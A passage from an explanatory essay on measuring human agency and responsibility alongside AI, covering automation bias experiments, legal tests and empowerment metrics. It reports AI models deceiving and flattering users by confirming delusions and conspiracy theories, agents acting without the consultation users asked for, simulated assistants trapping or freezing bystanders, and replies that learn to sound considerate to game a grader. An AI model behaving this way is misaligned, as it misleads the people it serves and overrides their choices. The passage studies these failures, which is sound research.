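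The formula compares the reviewer's answers with the machine's but doesn't show why they match. The reviewer may be copying the machine, or both may be responding to the same facts, so "causal" is too strong a word for what the score measures. Douer and Meyer define responsibility as the person's unique contribution, and someone who would agree with the machine anyway contributes little that is unique. That definition is useful to a bank deciding whether to keep paying for a reviewer, but it doesn't settle whether the reviewer is making decisions.

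The score also requires many decisions by someone with stable habits, so learning and fatigue distort it. If a reviewer approves everything, H(X) is 0 and the score is undefined.

### Two experiments with rectangles

In 2019, Douer and Meyer tested the model on students who played factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and the student had to decide whether it was intact or defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed an automatic aid's classification, and the students learned after each item whether they had been right.

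The first experiment had 60 students. Half did an easy version of the task, in which the lengths overlapped little, and half did a hard one. Every student used both a weak aid, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. Douer and Meyer calculated the score that a perfectly rational inspector would have and compared it with the students' scores.

| Student's task | Aid | Rational score | Students' average score |
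|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard task and the strong aid made the largest error. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the aid too often, and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Their high score therefore came from poor judgement, and an employer who rewarded high scores would have rewarded the wrong people.

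The second experiment repeated the result with 30 new students on the hard task. They scored 43% on average, compared with 12% for a rational person. The students also used a strong aid set to catch almost every defect, which meant it flagged 65% of intact items. As the model predicted, they relied on this aid much less, scoring 85% compared with 73% for a rational person.

### The cheese factory

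*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor indicates that a full tank is empty. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels. Climbing up to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs about 750 shekels, because it delays production.

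The alert is right 99.975% of the time, so the easiest policy is to always obey it, even when the operator has doubts. An operator who does this is completely predictable and scores 0.

The researchers then told five employees about an incident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the person in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, finance chief and quality manager held that person fully responsible.

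Douer and colleagues compare the managers' view to the well-known bias of blaming people for what their situation made them do. But the supervisor had a reasonable point, because in the story the shift manager had filled that tank half an hour earlier and the operator could have called him. The calculation includes only two responses, flushing the tank and climbing up to look. If it included a quick call, the best policy might be to call whenever in doubt, and the operator's score would no longer be exactly 0.

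### Judging one past decision

An average over many decisions does little to help an investigator judge a single one. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading. The chief executive resigned, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two further scores to help judge such cases.

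The first compares three estimates of how likely each possible situation was. One uses only the machine's information, one uses only the person's own, and one combines them. If D is the distance between two estimates:

Resp = D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, own)]

The score is 0 if the person's own information changed nothing, 1 if the machine's information changed nothing, and 0.5 if both sources point to the same estimate. This partly fixes the flaw in the original measure, which gives a careful reviewer who agrees with the machine almost no credit.

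The second score measures how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew at the time. The best available action scores 1, and worse actions score less. A banker who ignored a warning might still score well if the system's warnings were nearly always false.

The inputs are hard to find. An investigator would need to know what the person had read before deciding and what it would have led them to believe without the machine, and few organisations record either. The first score also assumes that the person combined the information perfectly, so it describes an ideal reviewer, who may differ from the one under investigation.

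### How much of a text comes from the prompt?

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, apply a similar idea to writing. Let x be what the person typed and y the text that came out. A language model assigns every text a probability, and the less probable the text, the more information it contains:

I(y) = −log p(y)

Knowing the person's input usually makes the output less surprising. The reduction is I(x;y), the information that the input and the output share, and the human contribution is that reduction as a proportion of the total:

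Human contribution = I(x;y) / I(y)

If an essay contains 1,000 bits of information on its own and 700 given the prompt, the human contribution is 300/1,000, or 30%.

The researchers tested the measure on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. As expected, it was highest when the AI polished a complete human text, and lower when the AI started from a summary, a title or just a subject. Human judges agreed with its ranking in about 96% of 1,500 pairs, although the researchers chose only pairs whose scores on the measure differed by more than 0.1. In two real ChatGPT conversations, a request to edit a text scored 93% and a request for creative writing scored 16%.

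The measure tracks where the information in a text came from, not who made the decisions, so a student who pastes in a classmate's essay and asks for better grammar would get a high score. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only text, doesn't assess creativity, and may miss what people contribute by selecting and editing the output. They found it robust to the two ways of gaming it that they tested, but expect that more sophisticated attacks could work.

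Even a version that counted selection would give it little weight. Choosing the best of 64 drafts supplies six bits, less than 1% of a 1,000-bit essay. When Analyst A changed his report's conclusion from yes to no, he supplied at most one bit, though that change was the most important thing in the report. Bits measure how much information someone supplied, regardless of how much depended on it.

### Change the advice, the facts or the aim

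An experiment can show whether a reviewer copies a machine's recommendations or independently agrees with them, which records alone can't show. The experimenter gives the reviewer a set of loan applications, reverses the machine's recommendation on a random half, and checks whether the decisions change. A reviewer who copies the machine 98% of the time will approve 98% of the applications it recommends approving and 2% of those it recommends rejecting. Since the recommendations shown were random, only they can explain the gap of 96 percentage points. A careful reviewer who never looks at the recommendations will show no gap.

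The first test cannot distinguish a reviewer who really decides from one who tosses a coin, so another is necessary. The second test is to keep the recommendation the same but change a relevant fact in the file, such as the applicant's income. A third is to change the reviewer's goal, for example by telling them that the bank now wants to avoid all risky loans.

| Reviewer | Responsibility score | Reverse the advice | Change a relevant fact | Change the aim |
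|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the machine, with 2% slips | 0.14 | Decision changes | No change | No change |
| Judges independently, 99% accurate | 0.14 | No change | Decision changes | Decision changes |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | No change | No change | No change |

Most real reviewers fall somewhere between these types. It is sensible to give a reliable machine some weight, as the students with the hard task should have done, so reviewers aren't always at fault when they change their decision after the advice changes. Planting a clear error is a better way to test whether reviewers check the advice, because a competent reviewer ought to reject it.

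In the third test, Analyst B might tell a generative AI that the firm now wants to avoid risk. The AI may then reverse its conclusion about Lisbon, and she may adopt the new conclusion as readily as the old one. The result would then depend on her goal but not on her judgement. She has more agency than someone whose AI ignores the instruction, but less than Analyst A.

A bank could run such tests without harming anyone by adding old applications with deliberately wrong recommendations to a reviewer's queue. It would need many of these applications, because even a reviewer who misses nearly one error in ten could catch 30 out of 30 by luck.

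Testing only the final choice can miss an earlier influence. *Does the human still make the decision?*, a blog post by benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, gives the example of a public consultation. If AI sorts thousands of responses into themes, officials may choose freely among policies, but the themes help determine which policies they consider. One could test this by giving officials different but equally accurate summaries of the same responses. If their decisions changed, the summary would be part of the decision.

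### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, mostly to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestion or overlook a problem it didn't flag. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because many participants would have made the same mistakes alone. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones that the puzzles are designed to provoke, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The 15-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that participants were far more likely to override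 wrong answers when they had incentives for accuracy and immediate feedback. Even then, wrong advice lowered accuracy.

Feedback seems especially important. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right AI 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

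The researchers chose questions that people find hard. In a preliminary test, students averaged 47% on them, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. People may be better at spotting bad advice on subjects they know, but many people ask for advice on unfamiliar subjects.

Experts also accept wrong advice, though apparently less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560), but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. The rate must have been higher among cases where wrong advice contradicted a correct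 expert.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had experts do tasks like their real work, whereas five of the nine that did recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI's output. That is plausible, but the experts also knew more, so these studies can't show whether motivation or knowledge explains the difference.

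People also reject advice they should accept. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public advice that contradicted their first answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice, but they were not noticeably more willing to accept correct advice. An organisation that only counts how often its staff overrule the machine therefore cannot tell whether they are using judgement or being stubborn.

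The effort it takes to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. If a reviewer can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject, the form's designer has influenced the decision.

### Tracking and tracing

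Philosophers and lawyers usually ask whether a person has meaningful control over a machine, not how many bits the person contributed. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The first, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, tracing, requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

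Tracking resembles the tests that change the facts and the aim. It doesn't require anyone to approve each action, so an automatic brake could satisfy it by stopping the car whenever the driver would have good reason to stop.

Douer and Meyer instead assume that meaningful control requires the person to have some causal responsibility. They cite an imaginary weapons operator who sits in a closed room and presses "fire" every time a light comes on. The operator is in the loop but has no information of his own, so he scores 0. He doesn't meet the philosophers' conditions for control either, but his commander might, if the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander understands how it works. Similarly, the cheese factory operator who always obeys the alert contributes nothing unique, but the managers who chose the sensor and the flushing rule may have a good deal of control over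 the milk.

The two approaches conflict as machines improve. A machine that responded perfectly to everyone's reasons would satisfy tracking but reduce a rational supervisor's responsibility score to 0. Tracking is the better test of whether the outcome reflects human goals, while the score is better at identifying supervisors whose employers hold them responsible for outcomes they could hardly affect.

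Tracking and tracing are harder to measure, though. People disagree about which reasons are relevant, and dozens of engineers may each understand only part of a system. Someone has to turn these conditions into specific tests, such as whether a named person can predict what the machine will do in 20 unfamiliar cases.

### Human involvement in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to comply by having an employee click "approve". Douer and Meyer warn that this could formally satisfy the rule while the employee contributes almost nothing to the decision.

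European data-protection authorities say in their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Authority and competence are necessary for a real decision, but they don't guarantee one. For example, a senior loan officer can have both and still approve 200 recommendations an hour, which is too fast to consider each one properly.

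In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

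Like the responsibility measure, the ruling is based on how much the score influences the decision, not on who formally makes it, and it has the same ambiguity. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because it copies the score, or because its own checks reach the same conclusion. To find out which, a regulator could give the bank's staff old applications with altered scores and see whether their decisions change.

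In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposed text keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide how much human involvement exempts a decision from the rule.

### Control over expression in American copyright

Under American copyright law, authorship depends on who controlled the expression in a work, meaning the particular words, lines or colours, and not on who had the idea or worked hardest. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) quotes the Office's reasoning that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". People can still have rights in their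 own expression if it remains perceptible in the output, or in the way they select, arrange or modify the material.

Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the AI tool Midjourney, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued. *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) summarises the Office's position that time, effort and repeated attempts don't replace human creation. Allen compares using AI to using a camera. The Office replies that the AI determined the final expression, and that Allen could have registered only the edits he made afterwards.

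The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* reports that the Copyright Office compares prompting to a "throw of the dice". The comparison works well for a single prompt but less well for someone who keeps prompting until they get the image they want, because they choose which result to keep even though they don't control each one. Allen's image might pass the test of changing the aim, since he would presumably have kept a different picture if he had wanted one. It could still fail the copyright test, because wanting a particular kind of picture is an idea and the law protects only expression.

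No American court has yet decided how much human control is enough for authorship. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, who had listed his AI system as the sole author of an image. That left in place a ruling that an author must be human, but Thaler had claimed no human contribution, so the courts did not need to decide how much would count. In late November, Myers (2026) reported in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* that Allen's case was still pending and that both sides had asked the judge to decide it without a trial.

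Ankit Sahni's case may test the boundary more directly. He photographed a sunset and had AI software redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused registration because the software had generated the expressive elements, and Sahni sued in May 2026. Unlike Allen, he began with his own photograph, so a court may have to decide how much of it is still perceptible in the result.

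### Feeling in control

Asking people whether they made a decision is the simplest test, but their answers may be wrong, as the experiments with electrical muscle stimulation suggest. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had pairs of people move a cursor together over pictures of small objects. One member of each pair was secretly working for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. If the other person had heard the object's name through headphones just before the stop, they were more likely to say they had intended the stop.

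People can also defend a choice they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many cited features of the face they had rejected as reasons for choosing it.

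Neither experiment involved AI, but a chatbot's suggestion also puts an idea in someone's mind just before they act. Gideon Nave told Wharton Executive Education that people who surrender a decision to AI adopt it as their own without realising they handed it over. His experiments with Shaw support this only indirectly, because they measured confidence, not whether people thought an answer was theirs. Participants with access to AI were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

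Douer and Meyer's students were better judges of their own contribution. After using each aid, they rated how much they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. Across the six combinations of student and aid, their average ratings closely followed their measured contribution (correlation 0.94). Even the students who overestimated their ability knew roughly how much they were contributing.

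But the ratings depended more on how good the aid seemed than on how much the students had contributed. The two were related in this study because students who saw that an aid was good generally relied on it more. Someone who mistakes a bad AI for a good one, or who thinks highly of an AI but likes to overrule it, might give a much less accurate answer. The students had also made 100 simple decisions with each aid and learned immediately whether each was right. A manager who uses an AI to help decide whether to open an office in Lisbon may wait years to learn whether the decision was right, and will never learn what would have happened otherwise.

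## Can agency be measured by what people are able to achieve and whether it is their own?

An experiment that reverses an AI's advice can show whether a loan officer decides her own cases, but not how much she is able to do, which is little if her screen has only an "approve" and a "reject" button. Researchers in robotics and AI safety have tried to measure agency by what a person could bring about. Others have asked whether what people bring about is what they really want.

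### Influence over the future

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure they called empowerment, the greatest influence, in bits, that an agent's actions can have on future states. They took the idea from channel capacity, which engineers use to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the person's actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end. If A is the action, S′ the later state and I(A;S′) the information they share:

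Empowerment = the maximum of I(A;S′) over all ways of choosing A

Suppose a woman sits at a panel of eight buttons, each of which lights a different lamp. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If someone rewires the panel so that each pair of buttons lights the same lamp, she can light only four lamps and has 2 bits, although she still has eight buttons. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log₂ N bits, and actions that change nothing give 0. Unreliable control falls in between. If she has two buttons and each lights the other's lamp 10% of the time, she has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

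The woman has her 3 bits even if she never touches the panel. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, stresses that the measure concerns only potential influence. Douer and Meyer's responsibility score, by contrast, depends on what people actually do. A man who lets an AI run his household but could redirect it at any moment has a low responsibility score and high empowerment.

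Engineers have built assistants designed to raise a person's empowerment, partly because such an assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Empowerment is hard to compute exactly, so they use stand-ins. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, mention one based on how widely the end results vary when the person acts at random. But even an exact calculation would leave out the person's goals, so a choice among eight lamps in an empty cellar would count for as much as a choice among eight job offers.

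### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put goals back in. Drawing on Sen's capability approach, they list the goals a person might have and ask how likely the person would be to reach each one if they pursued it. This chance, C, is slightly lower for goals that take longer to reach. The person's power, in bits, is:

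Power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum includes every goal on the list, even those the person doesn't currently have. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters, and Heitzig and Potham recommend setting it to 2.

Suppose a man has just moved to Portugal, and there are 16 things he might want from the authorities, such as a tax number or a residence permit. Alone, he could apply for only four of them, with a 50% chance of getting each. One AI assistant does all the paperwork for whichever of the 16 he chooses and succeeds 90% of the time. Another also does all the paperwork but chooses what to apply for itself. It always chooses the same parking permit and always gets it.

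| Situation | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | log₂(4 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1 | 0 bits |
| Assistant that works on any of 16 goals | log₂(16 × 0.9²) = log₂ 12.96 | 3.7 bits |
| Assistant that works on one goal of its own | log₂(1 × 1²) = log₂ 1 | 0 bits |

Both assistants do all the work, so measures based on the share of work would treat them as equals. The formula has no term for who does the work. With the first assistant, the man has as much power as someone who can freely choose among about 13 certain outcomes. With the second, he has no choice at all. (Strictly, Heitzig and Potham also count one goal as already attained. Including it would change the scores to 1, 3.8 and 1 bits, in the same order.)

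The tie between the first and last rows is less convincing. Alone, the man has a fair chance of getting any of four things he might want, which seems better than getting a parking permit he never asked for. The rows tie because an exponent of 2 penalises unreliable success heavily. With an exponent of 1, he would have 1 bit alone and still 0 with the second assistant.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from requirements for a measure of power. Adding an unreachable goal should not change the result. Reliable control over a few goals should count for more than weak control over many, so ζ must be greater than 1. Power over two unrelated parts of life should add up, which is why the formula uses a logarithm.

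These requirements don't determine the exact value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 because it makes the measure symmetric. Someone who can choose any of *k* outcomes with certainty has log₂ *k* bits, and with ζ = 2, someone whose outcome is picked from the *k* uniformly at random has −log₂ *k* bits. The symmetry is mathematically convenient, but it isn't evidence of how people value a reliable choice relative to a wide one.

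### Mistakes, menus and lost skill

Unlike empowerment, goal-attainment power allows for human error. Suppose a person is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With eight options, they pick the right one 56% of the time and have about 1.3 bits of power. With 100 options, they pick the right one only 8% of the time, and their power falls to −0.5 bits, which is less than if they got the same outcome whatever they did. Their empowerment would rise from 3 bits to 6.6, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

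Human errors also affect how often an assistant should ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each extra step reduces the value of success by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, the discounted chance that the person gets what they want is 89%. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 96%, but asking a second time lowers it slightly.

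The formula is much less sensitive to lost skill. Suppose the helpful assistant in Portugal is unavailable 20% of the time. The man's power is 3.16 bits if he can still get four of the 16 things half the time on his own, and 3.05 bits if he has forgotten how to get any of them, a difference of about a tenth of a bit. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could discourage dependence by making an AI system assume that it may break down or even turn against people. The size of the penalty for dependence would depend on the probability the designers assigned to such a failure.

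A bigger problem is the list of goals. Every goal counts equally, so 16 shades of beige paint add as much as 16 careers. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in more variations than others, and that this leaves room for error and manipulation. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which would stop anyone from choosing a convenient list. But nobody cares about most states of the world, so the problem of the lamps in the cellar would return.

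### A link between the two measures

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect empowerment and goal-attainment power through a third quantity. Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If a person is equally likely to have any of four goals, it can't exceed 2 bits. For goals that don't overlap, they prove that:

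minimum guaranteed by goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

The first part holds because when people reliably reach their goals, the outcomes make those goals easy to identify. For example, an observer who sees a man come home with a residence permit can guess that he wanted one. The second part holds because a person's goal can affect the world only through their actions, so goal revelation can't exceed the influence those actions could have.

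The reverse doesn't hold for either part. To show this for empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals, seven irrelevant switches and three moves. If the robot lets only the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each move. Eight options at each of three moves give 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't reach any goal. If the robot lets only the goals work, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three moves, or none. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. (The match with the 3.7 bits of power in Portugal is a coincidence.) An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches. An app that lets people change every colour but hides the button for cancelling a subscription has much the same fault.

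A different weakness of goal revelation is that it can be high even when nobody gets what they want. If a drinks machine serves coffee to everyone who presses "tea" and tea to everyone who presses "coffee", an observer can still tell from the drink what each person wanted. In the paper's version, goal revelation is 0.9 bits whether people get what they want 90% of the time or never. This assumes that people keep pressing the same buttons. Real customers would soon learn to press the other one, so the problem matters most where people can't see that they got the wrong result or can't change what they do.

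These cases are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state 58% of the time, whereas two random picks would match only 2% of the time. They compare the 58% to a coin flip, which understates the agreement. However, the simulation favoured agreement because it had no irrelevant switches or swapped buttons.

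The most practical result is a lower bound on goal revelation that companies could calculate from usage records. This bound compares how often people get what they were pursuing with how often the same results would match a goal picked at random. The helpful assistant in Portugal succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance, so goal revelation is at least 3.3 bits out of a possible 4. The assistant that always gets a parking permit matches the man's goal one time in 16, the same as chance, so the lower bound is 0.

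Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose this as a way to watch for gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control over society. A company would need to know what each user wanted, which ordinary logs often don't show. The researchers also warn against training AI systems on the result, because that could reward the systems for corrupting the measurement.

### When helping one person harms another

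An assistant can increase one person's power by reducing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulation. A user and a bystander walked to changing targets on a small grid with walls and boxes, while an assistant moved the boxes. The researchers trained the assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and serve it. The table shows the share of random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

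| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Harming the bystander was not an explicit part of either kind of training. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-serving version treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the other version already expected the bystander to move at random and planned around those movements.

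We can infer little about real offices or hospitals from the percentages, because the paper's definition includes any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, and the simulated bystanders couldn't adapt or complain. The difference between the two columns is more informative, since the layouts were the same. It shows that the harm depends heavily on what the designers ask the assistant to maximise.

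Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of having the assistant aim to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. With this change, the user also reached fewer targets.

Heitzig and Potham propose a formula for whole populations that gives most weight to the people with the least power. At one setting, if an AI takes away one person's last bit of power, no gain for three others who started with one bit each can make up for that loss. They recognise that this may seem extreme but defend it as a kind of minimum individual right.

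### Whose goals are they?

All these measures leave out where a person's goals came from. If an assistant talked the man in Portugal out of wanting citizenship, his power score would stay the same, because the formula counts what he could get if he wanted it. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI maximising human power might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another, if those beliefs helped them cooperate and reach more goals.

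Sharma and colleagues start from the person's own values. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his values can be empowered, even if he can achieve very few goals. A millionaire is disempowered, despite his wealth, if a chatbot has falsely convinced him that his family is spying on him.

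The main example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort his view of reality by convincing him that the forest is worthless scrub. It could distort his value judgement by pressuring him into putting jobs above wildlife when he cares more about wildlife. It could distort his action if he is short of time and lets it write a public comment that doesn't express his position.

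The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest for their potential to cause each kind of distortion, from none to severe, and looked for signs that the distortion had happened.

| Distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
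|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user relies on the AI for all moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column can't be read as a fraction of the one before it, because the researchers also looked for signs of harm in conversations with only moderate potential. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort reality. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them.

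The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. When the AI distorted reality, it mostly did so by agreeing with what users already believed, and less often by making things up. In one group of conversations, it treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy. In another, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, and the AI also told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

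### Potential harm and actual harm

A conversation with severe potential for harm may do no harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about an illness. Whether this disempowers the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interests. Similarly, someone who struggles to write an apology may send one that an AI wrote and still mean what it says.

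The clearest signs of actual harm came from users who acted on false beliefs or regretted what they had done. Some ended relationships or confronted people because of conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed. Others sent messages the AI had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

Sharma and colleagues think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low, since a person who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. Regret is also an imperfect test of authenticity. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them and so regretted nothing, while people often regret things they fully meant at the time. The study detected no distorted value judgements, but this is especially weak evidence that there were none, because someone whose values have shifted will judge the shift by the new values.

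The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human rating was "severe". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. They looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user who asked for one script later asked for many more.

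### Why approval ratings don't help

User ratings may not reveal which conversations are disempowering. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only for conversations that showed signs of distorted actions or value judgements, probably because those signs often included regret.

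The study shows that a high rating doesn't prove a conversation left the user's judgement intact. It doesn't establish that people prefer to be disempowered, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

This matters for training because developers often use a "preference model", which scores an AI's replies partly by what people like. The researchers tried one on 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering replies. Although the model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, choosing the replies it scored highest did not greatly change the share that were disempowering.

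The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of this, since the share also rose within those subjects. The researchers couldn't tell whether the AI had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### Testing the assistant instead

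Testing an AI is easier than finding out what happened to its users. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants for six behaviours relevant to human agency, including not manipulating users' values. Language models simulate the users' questions and grade the answers. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for agency overall, and more capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single overall score would have hidden the weakness most relevant to authenticity.

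*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a newer benchmark, found similar results. The models scored relatively low on user agency and thinking, particularly on avoiding intrusion into users' planning and on giving information in a way that preserved autonomy. The pass rate was zero on some of the planning criteria, so those criteria can't distinguish good assistants from bad ones. The researchers caution that the scoring rules may be partly to blame and need checking.

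Chatbots mostly give advice, but AI agents can also act for people, so they can override people's wishes in other ways. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) places 17 open-weight models between a simulated user and a simulated online platform. It tests whether the agent follows the user's latest wishes, resists the platform's steering and reports truthfully what it did. In 22% of episodes, agents submitted a detail without checking with the user, who had asked to be consulted about it.

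An agent could avoid that mistake by asking permission for everything, but then the user would have delegated nothing. The benchmark therefore also measures how much the agent burdens the user with questions and whether those questions were necessary. Heitzig and Potham calculate the same trade-off for confirmations.

Developers can run benchmarks of this kind on every new model before anyone uses it, but a considerate answer may have no effect on the person who reads it. An AI can also learn merely to sound considerate. Sharma and colleagues found that their own automated grader sometimes scored identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training a model against such a grader might produce more of these phrases without changing the advice.

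### What each measure needs and how a system could game it

| Measure | What it requires | What it misses | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
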